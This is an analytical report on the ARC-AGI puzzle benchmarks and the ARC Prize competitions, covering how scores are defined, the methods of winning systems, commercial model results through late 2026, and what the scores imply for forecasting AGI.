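# The ARC Prize technical reports and what they imply for forecasting AGI

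## What does an ARC-AGI score measure?

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI systems. The AI researcher François Chollet released the first version in 2019. He designed the puzzles to be easy for people and hard for machines, and to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. In June 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, an annual competition on the benchmark, which offered about $1.1 million in prizes in its first year. A nonprofit foundation of the same name runs the competition, builds new versions of the benchmark and tests commercial models on it.

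The ARC Prize organisers have written a technical report on each of the first two editions. *ARC Prize 2024*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), was published in December 2024 and revised a month later. *ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), followed in January 2026. Both treat benchmark scores as a measure of how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chollet defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems it was not designed or trained for. Forecasting AGI from the scores requires knowing what they measure, which has changed from one version of the benchmark to the next.

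### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet set out his reasoning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill at a known task is a poor sign of intelligence, he argues there, because developers can buy it. They can write their own knowledge of the task into the program, or they can train it on unlimited data. He proposes to measure how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. In simplified form:

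intelligence = average over tasks of [ value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

The last three terms rest on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Each is measured against the shortest program that does well enough on a task. "Priors" are the share of that solution program that the system already contains before training. "Experience" is the new and relevant information the system receives during training. "Generalisation difficulty" is the share of the solution program still missing given the system's starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples perfectly.

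Chollet illustrates the last idea with labelled points on a line, where −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The rule "true if above zero" fits both points but fails on the next one, −0.1, which is also true. If the rule that fits a task's examples also fits its new cases, the task has a generalisation difficulty of zero and adds nothing to a system's measured intelligence, however well the system does on it.

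No general procedure can find the length of the shortest program, so nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a real system. An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 score measures skill, as the share of puzzles solved. Chollet relies on the test's design to keep the denominator small. The puzzles require little prior knowledge, each rule comes with only a few examples, and the tasks used for scoring stay hidden. The score tracks efficiency only if the test-taker has not practised on huge numbers of similar puzzles, and by the end of 2024 researchers had released a synthetic collection of 400,000 of them.

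### The puzzles

Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. One rule turns the first grid of every pair (the input) into the second (the output). The test-taker then gets a new input and has to draw the output. Here is a simplified version of a puzzle from Chollet's paper, with every unmentioned cell black:

- First pair: the input is a row of eight cells, with a red cell at the far left and a blue cell in sixth place. In the output the blue cell is where it was and the red cell is in fifth place.
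- Second pair: the input is a column of eight cells, blue at the top and red at the bottom. In the output blue is still at the top and red is directly below it.
- Third pair: a red two-by-two square stands at the right edge of a larger grid, and a blue one stands at the left edge, level with it. In the output the red square stands right up against the blue one.
- Test: a blue bar fills the bottom row of a ten-by-ten grid, and a red L-shape floats near the top. What is the output?

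The L drops, without turning or changing shape, until it rests on the bar. Red things move towards blue things until they touch.

Solving this requires a notion of objects, movement and contact, but no language or schooling. Chollet calls such notions "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology. He lists four kinds: objects and elementary physics, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. Children typically have them before age four, according to the 2024 report. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled the exact list and that his puzzles may not capture it well.

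Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell takes one of ten values, shown to people as colours. The test-taker must also work out the size of the output grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The 2019 rules allowed three attempts at each test input, while ARC Prize allows two.

Success on such puzzles may not indicate broader intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstraction puzzle. Chollet raised much the same problem in 2019, when he listed among ARC's weaknesses that "test validity is not established", meaning that nobody had shown that people or machines who do well on ARC also do well at other things. He expected a human-level solver to be useful across a wide range of human tasks, but called that expectation highly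 speculative. He compared it to the AI pioneer Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would carry over to broad cognitive abilities, which it did not.

### Hidden tasks and compute limits

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks, of which 800 are public: 400 easy ones for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation. ARC Prize tests competition entries on the 100 tasks of the private evaluation set. The entries run offline, so these tasks should stay with the organisers. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 100 tasks, the semi-private evaluation set. It has not published those either, but they could leak because it has to send them to a company's servers to test the company's model.

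The two routes also have very different budgets. In 2024 a competition entry could use one graphics processor for twelve hours, which Chollet and colleagues price at about $10. An entrant on the public leaderboard for commercial models could spend up to $10,000. Systems that search through candidate answers can nearly always score higher with more compute, so the 2024 report treats a score as a measure of an approach at a particular budget, never of the approach alone. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the later competition limit as $50 for 120 tasks. It also plots scores against cost per task and omits any system that cost $10,000 or more to run.

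### From 20% to 33% in four years

Scores on the private set rose slowly at first. The winner of the 2020 competition, on the data-science platform Kaggle, solved 20% of the tasks by blind search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. After two more competitions, the best score was 33% in early 2024. Language models helped little in those years. GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks when researchers simply gave it the puzzles. The 2024 report takes the slow rise as a sign that progress towards AGI had stalled.

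A finding in the same report makes any score below about 50% hard to interpret. The organisers reviewed all the entries from 2020 and found that 49% of the hidden tasks had been solved by at least one team, and that all of these teams had used some form of brute-force search. Brute-force search, which involves very little of what Chollet means by intelligence, could therefore solve nearly half the test.

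The 49% somewhat overstates what brute force could score, because it counts a task as solved if any team got it right. A real entry that pooled all those programs would still have to choose which two or three answers to submit. Melanie Mitchell (2024) reports in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that an ensemble of the top two 2020 methods scored 31%. That is still close to the 33% that the field took until 2024 to reach, so the rise over those years is weak evidence of better abstraction.

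ARC-AGI-1 had other flaws. Four competitions used the same 100 private tasks and reported about 10,000 scores on them to participants, and each score revealed a little about the hidden answers. The public and private sets also seemed to differ in difficulty, so scores on one poorly predicted scores on the other.

### ARC-AGI-2

The second version, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, keeps the grids and makes the rules harder. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks with several interacting rules, tasks where each step depends on the result of the one before, and tasks where how a rule applies depends on context. In one task, the solver must stack shapes at the side of the grid, and the colour of their outline determines which side. In another, small rectangles within the grid show which colour to give to shapes with the same number of holes. The private and semi-private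 sets grew to 120 tasks each, and the organisers matched the sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point.

The search program that won in 2020 scores 17% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on that of ARC-AGI-2. The 2024 winner, which worked quite differently, also fell, from 56% to 2.5%. Chollet and colleagues regard anything under 5% as noise. At launch, ARC-AGI-2 was too hard for every method, so the low scores could not show whether it resisted brute force more than other approaches.

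### Which humans?

ARC Prize says that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-2. It paid 407 people for a 90-minute session, with a bonus for each correct task, and kept only the tasks that at least two of them had solved. As evidence of human performance on ARC-AGI-1, it cites two testers who took the private set. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on the public tasks, with about ten people attempting each one. The results depend heavily on whether one averages individual scores or counts the tasks that the group solved collectively.

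| Test | Whose performance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, private set | Two testers, separately | 97% and 98% |
| ARC-AGI-1, private set | The same two, pooled | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | Average crowd worker, two attempts | 60.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | Average crowd worker, three attempts | 64.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | At least one of about ten workers | 98.8% |
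| ARC-AGI-2 | Average over all attempts at test inputs | 66% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two testers per task | 100% |

A pooled figure shows that a task is fair, in the sense that ordinary people can do it, but not what an ordinary person would score. An AI system at 80% on ARC-AGI-1 would be well above the average crowd worker and well below the two testers. The crowd average may understate what people can do, since many workers dropped out and one in six solved nothing. LeGris and colleagues put the plausible range for three attempts at 55.9% to 68.9%. But they used the public tasks, which are probably easier than the private ones.

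The grand prize threshold of 85% is also loosely connected to human ability. Mitchell traces it in part to an earlier study in which crowd workers averaged 84% on 40 tasks, all from the easy training set.

### ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC Prize replaced the static puzzles with games in the third version, released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels that build on one another.

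The score no longer counts solved tasks. It compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a human took on first seeing the game. Thinking is free; only moves that affect the game count. If *h* is the human's count on a level and *a* the system's, the March paper defines

level score = min(1, *h* ÷ *a*)²

and gives an unfinished level zero. A system that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1% for the level, and one that needs twice as many as the human gets 25%. Level 1 then has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In a game of five levels, a system that matches the human on the first three and fails the last two earns (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. The overall score is the average over games. To save money, ARC Prize stops an official run on any level once the system has used five times the human number of actions.

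The human baseline in the March formula was the second-best of ten first-time players on each level, a demanding standard that ARC Prize relaxed within three weeks. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), since 14 April the baseline has been the median player, and the cap on a level score has risen from 1 to 1.15. If the second-best player took 20 actions on a level and the median player took 30, a system that also took 30 would have scored 44% in March and 100% in May, so comparisons between scores from before and after the change need care.

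momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the contrast ARC Prize draws, with humans at 100% and AI below 1%, is "basically p-hacking", a choice of statistics that guarantees the wanted result. There is something to this. The human 100% means that at least two of ten people finished each game, and ARC Prize discarded or reworked games that fell short. A typical first-time player would have scored well under 100% by the March formula. The further charge, that the metric is close to a binary test of matching the best humans, goes too far, since a system half as efficient as the baseline still earns a quarter of the credit.

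Very low scores are harder to interpret because different kinds of performance can produce the same score. The four models that ARC Prize tested at launch scored between 0% and 0.37%. Under the March formula, a system would score 0.27% if it finished only the first level of every five-level game, using five times as many actions as the human. A system that matched the human on the first level in 4% of the games and finished nothing else would get the same score.

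## How do the prize-winning systems solve the puzzles?

The leading ARC Prize entries do much of their computation after they receive a puzzle. Some search for a computer program that turns each example input into its output, a method called program synthesis or induction. Others use a neural network to predict the output grid directly, which is called transduction, and the best of these first retrain the network on the puzzle's own examples. In 2026, language models that write and test code for hours reached the top ranks. A rise in scores has different implications for forecasting if competitors found a better way to learn than if they practised on more puzzles or borrowed a stronger model.

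### Searching for a program

Brute-force search, the method that won in 2020, starts with a small programming language whose commands suit grid puzzles, such as "rotate the grid" or "crop to the largest object". The search then runs as follows:

1. Build every program that consists of one command, then every program of two commands, and so on.
2. Run each program on the example inputs and keep it only if it reproduces all the example outputs.
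3. Run the surviving programs on the test input and submit their results, usually starting with the shortest program.

The number of possible programs quickly becomes unmanageable as programs get longer. A language with 100 commands allows 10,000 programs of two commands and 100 million of four. According to Chollet and colleagues, progress until 2024 came mainly from better puzzle languages, notably one by Michael Hodel. The best single entry of this kind, by Agnis Liukis, reached 40% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1.

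A program can fit every example and still be wrong. In the puzzle where red shapes move towards blue ones, the three examples show red moving right, up and left. A program that handles only those three directions passes step 2 but fails the test, where red has to move down. Preferring short programs helps because "move towards blue" takes less code than a list of directions.

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replaced the blind enumeration with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. GPT-4o received a task's example pairs and wrote thousands of Python programs that might turn each input into its output. An interpreter ran each program on the examples. GPT-4o then tried to repair the most promising failures, and the programs that did best on the examples supplied the answers.

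Greenblatt's system solved 42% of the public evaluation tasks and 43% of the semi-private ones. When ARC Prize asked GPT-4o for the output grid directly, it scored 9% and 5%. Most of Greenblatt's score therefore came from generating many programs and checking them, without changing the model.

Chollet and colleagues estimate that the method would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. They add that search guided by a language model had not clearly beaten brute force, since both scored around 40% "with comparable compute budgets". But the budgets were probably not comparable. Greenblatt's leaderboard allowed roughly 1,000 times the spending of the offline competition in which Liukis scored 40%, so the comparison probably overstates how well the language model did against brute force.

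### Training on the puzzle's own examples

A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed after training. Test-time training changes them again for each new puzzle. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of the team MindsAI pioneered this on ARC in 2023. MindsAI had the highest score in the 2024 competition, 55.5%, but could not win a prize because it kept its code private. First prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5% with their own version of test-time training.

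Ekin Akyürek and colleagues published another version in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). The two published methods differ in detail, but the basic recipe for a task with three example pairs looks like this:

1. Hold out one pair. The network gets the other two as examples and has to predict the held-out output, whose correct answer is known. Doing this with each pair in turn gives three practice puzzles.
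2. Rotate and reflect each practice puzzle. A square has eight symmetries, counting the one that leaves it alone, so there are now 24 puzzles.
3. Swap the colours in each of those in, say, ten different ways. That makes 3 × 8 × 10 = 240 training items.
4. Fine-tune the network on these items, either by adjusting all its weights or by training a small set of additional ones.
5. Give the network the real test input in several rotated and recoloured versions, undo the changes in its answers, and submit the two grids that come up most often.

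Each change applies to a whole practice puzzle, so the underlying rule stays the same even though the colours or directions differ. "Red moves towards blue" might become "green moves towards yellow" with the grid on its side. The 240 items still contain only three examples' worth of evidence about the rule, but they discourage the network from relying on a particular colour or direction. The ARChitects used the same idea to choose between candidate answers, favouring those that remained stable when the team transformed the puzzle.

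Chollet and colleagues report that no transductive system without test-time training scored above 11%, and they take the gap between these systems and those with test-time training as proof that networks with fixed weights cannot generalise to new tasks. The 11% must refer to a narrower group than the wording suggests, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored 14% on the semi-private set from a direct prompt, according to their own leaderboard.

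Practice before the test also explains part of the gap. MindsAI trained its model on the public evaluation tasks and on synthetic puzzles. Other teams could use the collection of 400,000 synthetic puzzles or Hodel's Re-ARC, a generator that produces endless new examples of the 400 public training tasks. Akyürek and colleagues' entry scored 62.8% on the public evaluation set and 47.5% on the semi-private one. ARC Prize treats a difference of more than ten points as a sign of overfitting, meaning a system has adapted too closely to the tasks its developers could see. Some of the 15.3-point difference here may be because the public tasks are easier.

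### Why induction and transduction solve different puzzles

When transduction began to work in late 2023, researchers noticed that it solved rather different tasks from program search. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li et al., 2024), which won first prize in that year's paper competition, compared the two approaches by training networks of the same design on the same puzzles, some to write programs and some to predict output grids. The networks that wrote programs did better on exact calculations and on rules that combine several concepts, while those that predicted grids did better on looser, more perceptual patterns.

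Program synthesis and direct prediction suit different puzzles. Counting the blue cells and drawing a bar of that length takes a few lines of Python, but a network that predicts the grid directly can easily be off by one. Direct prediction is better suited to recognising which shape looks damaged and restoring it, because a programmer would struggle to define "damaged". A computer can check a program against the examples before anyone submits an answer, so a sensible hybrid tries program synthesis first and turns to direct prediction if no program fits.

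According to Chollet and colleagues, program search combines a few simple commands into long chains, while test-time training draws on the vast number of specialised functions already in a network's weights and recombines them only slightly.

A later experiment also supports hybrids. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program searcher with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. Case and Danger then combined it with the 2025 competition winner, a transductive system that had scored 24.03%, and the pair reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The leaderboard and the final ranking use different hidden tasks, so the exact gain is uncertain.

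### Refinement loops in 2025

The 2025 competition moved to ARC-AGI-2, on which the previous year's winning system scored only 2.5%. In their report on the 2025 results, Chollet and colleagues call the leading methods "refinement loops". A system produces a candidate solution to one task, gets feedback on how good it is, improves it and repeats. The candidate can be a program, an English description of the rule, or the weights of a network.

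Two entries in the paper competition are the simplest examples of the idea. Both repeatedly generate candidate rules and check them until one reproduces all the examples. Jeremy Berman's system evolves English descriptions of the rule, while Eric Pang's evolves Python programs and builds a library of useful pieces as it goes.

The label "refinement loop" is too broad to explain what changed in 2025. In 2024, Greenblatt's system was already repairing its programs in response to test results. Chollet and colleagues also count test-time training, which the 2024 winners used, as a refinement loop.

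The 2025 winner, NVARC, built directly on the ARChitects' 2024 entry. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA reused its test-time training and added a large amount of synthetic puzzle data. NVIDIA describes the result as a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters (weights). It scored 24.03% at a computing cost of $0.20 per task, which excludes the cost of generating the data and training the model beforehand. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. Their new system repeatedly revised a draft of the grid, whereas their 2024 model wrote out its answer piece by piece. MindsAI was third with 12.64%, and nobody else reached 7%.

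#### The Tiny Recursive Model

First prize in the 2025 paper competition went to a much smaller system. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the model that the ARChitects used in 2024, and it contains no language model. It keeps three things in memory: the puzzle, its current answer, and a block of numbers that serves as scratch paper. In each round the network does two things:

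1. It updates the scratch paper several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous scratch work.
2. It updates the answer, using the new scratch work.

The model runs the same small network for at most 16 rounds before it outputs the answer, so it can correct an early mistake without more parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Chollet and colleagues call this approach "zero-pretraining" and describe it as fitting a fresh network to one task, using only that task's examples. This description understates how much data the Tiny Recursive Model uses, since it trains on the examples of many puzzles together. A similar model, described by Vakde in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, starts from random weights and trains on all the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. Training takes an hour and a half on one consumer graphics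 card, and the model roughly matches the Tiny Recursive Model on both benchmarks.

#### CompressARC

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains only on that puzzle. It is based on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. If a rule accounts for the example grids, describing them with the rule and a few details takes less space than listing every cell.

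Searching directly for the shortest description would run into the same explosion of possibilities as brute-force program search. Liao and Gu instead use a smooth measure of description length, which ordinary neural-network training can reduce step by step. As the network learns to reproduce the puzzle's known grids from less and less information, it also fills in the missing output.

CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes for each on a consumer graphics card. It scores 4% on ARC-AGI-2, where ARC Prize regards scores below 5% as noise. NVARC scored far higher after training on a great many similar puzzles, but CompressARC may be the more impressive system by Chollet's definition of intelligence, which divides skill by prior knowledge and experience. CompressARC had no experience beyond the puzzle it was solving, though Liao and Gu did give it some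 prior knowledge by designing the network to treat rotated and recoloured grids alike.

### Coding agents in 2026

ARC Prize ran two competitions in 2026, on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and released the results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%. Four teams passed 85% and shared a $150,000 bonus. The research company Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56% and came second on ARC-AGI-2, while Chen came second on ARC-AGI-3.

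Chen also received the first ARC-AGI grand prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). In 2025, only teams that scored above 85% could win the grand prize. Under the 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, that threshold applies to the bonus instead, and the $275,000 grand prize goes to the best written account of a solution.

Because competition entries run offline, they cannot call on commercial models such as GPT and Claude. The hardware limits were as follows:

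| Competition | Hardware for one entry | Time limit | Highest final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | One P100 (16 GB of memory) | 12 hours | 55.5% |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | Four L4s (96 GB in total) | 12 hours | 24.03% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | Four L4s (96 GB in total) | 12 hours | 91.25% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | One RTX PRO 6000 (96 GB) | 9 hours | 72.56% |

On ARC-AGI-2, the hardware stayed the same from 2025 to 2026, so the rise from 24% to 91% came from better models and methods. The limits do not cover the computing power used to train those models. Commercial systems that play ARC-AGI-3 online work under much looser conditions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists several that have no time limit and whose developers report their own scores on the public games.

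Faisal gives no details of Chen's method, but *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ranked near the top in both competitions. It is built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The model's 176 billion parameters would fill 352 GB at the usual 16 bits each, more than three times the memory available. Frieder deletes some of the model's specialised sub-networks and compresses the rest to three bits per parameter. The compression alone would reduce the model to about 66 GB.

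For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model work on a puzzle independently, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace. Another agent, the refiner, inspects their solutions and revises the proposed output grids. This is recognisably Greenblatt's 2024 approach, except that the model now decides what to test and how to respond to a failure.

The games of ARC-AGI-3 call for a different routine, because the agent has to discover the rules by playing:

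1. The agent forms a guess about how the game works and tries a short series of moves to test it.
2. It records in files which rules it has confirmed and which guesses it has ruled out, along with any scripts worth using again.
3. When the conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can handle at once, the agent carries on from its files.

Frieder's system keeps everything it learns about a particular game in those files and in the running conversation. It does not retrain the model on the test games, so it does not use the technique that won in 2024 and 2025. However, one of Frieder's final submissions for each competition used weights trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

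Frieder's best scores, 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, come from the leaderboard that was visible during the competition. The official ranking uses a separate set of hidden tasks, so the 75.56% does not show that Frieder's system was better than Tufa Labs' winning system.

Tufa Labs had already led the ARC-AGI-3 competition at the end of June with an agent called The Duck. According to ARC Prize, The Duck turns the state of the game into Python variables, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model writes code to examine them and choose a move. The model can view the board as a picture or as a grid of text, and can zoom in on parts of it. When the record of the game gets too long, the system discards the oldest messages. The second- and third-placed entries in June were simpler: a model chose its next moves from pictures of the board without writing code.

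The paper that won first prize in 2026 was also about memory. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors kept a complete history of what the model had seen and done, and let the model search it with code.

Small networks also improved, though much less. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score from NVARC, whose model was about fifty times the size. Better ways of learning from few examples evidently contributed to the year's progress.

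They probably explain little of the jump to 91%. Tufa Labs attributed The Duck's gains to better base models and the use of images, and found that hand-made tools hurt its performance. Frieder partly disagrees and credits many complementary choices in design and training. But much of that engineering is there to make a very large model run fast enough on modest hardware. If better base models explain most of the jump, the 2026 competition mainly measured how capable downloadable language models had become. A forecaster who already accounts for general progress in language models should then give the competition results little additional weight.

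## Do the scores of o3 and later models show general reasoning?

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers). An early version scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The 2024 report, first published earlier that month, does not discuss o3.

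Two years later, the best models score above 90% on all three versions of the benchmark, at least under favourable conditions. People still disagree about whether the models do this by reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Critics have attributed the scores to practice on similar puzzles, better reading of the grids, use of rules the designers never intended, and the software around the models.

### What the o3 preview did and what it cost

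ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs. o3 made six attempts at each task in one run and 1,024 in the other, which used about 172 times the compute. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt on the semi-private tasks, so the extra compute went to more attempts rather than longer ones.

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize borrowed the token prices of other models and changed its estimate twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figure of $6,677 for the cheaper run on the 400 public tasks, which implies about $60 per million tokens. Applying each price to the token counts for the semi-private set gives roughly these costs per task:

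| Pricing | Per million tokens | Six attempts (75.7%) | 1,024 attempts (87.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025, based on o1-pro | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025, based on o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

At the March price, even the cheaper run would have cost about $20,000 in total, twice the leaderboard's limit. At the December 2025 price, it would cost well under the limit. ARC Prize seems to have missed one entry in the last revision, because its cost table still lists the cheaper run on the public set at $167 per task, which matches the March price. The December price would make it about $22. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

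Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and offered an explanation that he labelled speculation. An ordinary language model, he argued, stores millions of small programs learned from text and retrieves one that fits the prompt, but cannot combine them into a new one. He suggested that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, each a program written in plain language, while another model rated how promising they were. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, which searches through possible moves. He thought the use of plain-language programs was a weakness because, unlike Python code, they need another model to evaluate them, and that model can be wrong.

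Six separate attempts, with some way of choosing between the answers, would use as many tokens as a search of this kind, so the token counts do not show that one took place. Chollet also wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything", which went beyond the evidence, since OpenAI had not disclosed the architecture.

The comparison with GPT-4o also exaggerates how far o3 was ahead of other systems. According to the same post, a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could by then score 81% on the private set. But such an ensemble combines many teams' work on one benchmark, while o3 was a single model that could also do many other tasks.

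### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 1.9% and 2.9%, both within the range ARC Prize treats as noise. Chollet had guessed in December that the preview might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2.

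At high effort, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off the leaderboard because answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first.

It is hard to say why the score fell from 75.7% to 53%, because the released model differed from the preview in several ways that could have lowered it. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the preview's training had included 75% of the public training set, while the released model had no direct training on ARC. The released model also had less compute at test time, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and product use.

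### Scores through November 2026

Reasoning models did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 for only a few months longer. In June 2025, ARC Prize reported "common and complete failure" on it among systems from every major lab. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, according to ARC Prize (2025), and a refinement system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54% at $30 per task.

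The table below follows the leading models from there, mostly using ARC Prize's *Results*. For ARC-AGI-3, the table gives scores for two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the provider adapter uses the memory features that a company built for its own models.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
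|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, six attempts | Dec 2024 | 75.7% | – | – | – |
| o3, medium effort | Apr 2025 | 53% | 2.9% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Dec 2025 | – | 37.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
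| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

For the GPT models, the first two scores are the best in each model family. The standard-harness scores for November come from two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's list does not include the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but if 79% is the standard result, the higher score almost certainly comes from an adapter.

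ARC-AGI-1 is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best systems. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list since June 2026 have the same score, 98.5%.

ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 clearly do not measure the same ability. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2 when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and 72.44%. The harness may account for some of the gap between them on ARC-AGI-3. Still, anyone who took a high ARC-AGI-2 score as proof of general reasoning would have expected much higher early scores on ARC-AGI-3's games.

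### Practice on similar puzzles

Responding to the o3 result in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), Melanie Mitchell argued that a solver with the abilities ARC is meant to test should need little training on the domain or the individual task, and should not need enormous amounts of computation. The o3 preview did badly on both counts. Its training on the public training set was within the rules, and the competition teams trained on that set too. But ARC Prize had no version of the preview without that training for comparison, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped.

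By 2025, the worry had broadened to what Chollet and colleagues call "knowledge overfitting", in which high scores depend on training data that resembles the hidden tasks. This can happen even if a model has never seen the hidden tasks. If the public and hidden puzzles are similar enough, practice on the public ones and on synthetic imitations will improve performance on the hidden ones.

ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, an ARC-AGI-2 task as grids of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to the digits by the colours that ARC assigns to them, such as green for 3. Its training data must therefore have included ARC material. This does not show that its score depended on that material, because the colour code appears in any public program that displays the puzzles, and knowing the code does not help with finding a puzzle's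 rule.

The best check on knowledge overfitting is a new format. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every model scored under 1%, which fits the idea that earlier scores had relied on familiarity with grid puzzles. Scores rose quickly once the format was public. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the release and could have trained it on similar games. Opus 5 scored far higher than Anthropic's earlier Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Fable 5. If its ARC-AGI-3 gain had come entirely from better general reasoning, some of that gain should have shown up on Witness too.

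This is one small benchmark, and it covers only one step in the rise from under 1% to 100%. Practicing a type of game is also different from knowing the answers. ARC Prize's human testers had presumably played video games before, and the models still had to work out the rules of hidden games. The objection does seriously weaken the scores as a measure of efficiency in Chollet's sense, because his formula divides by experience, and the amount of experience is unknown for commercial models.

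### Reading the grid

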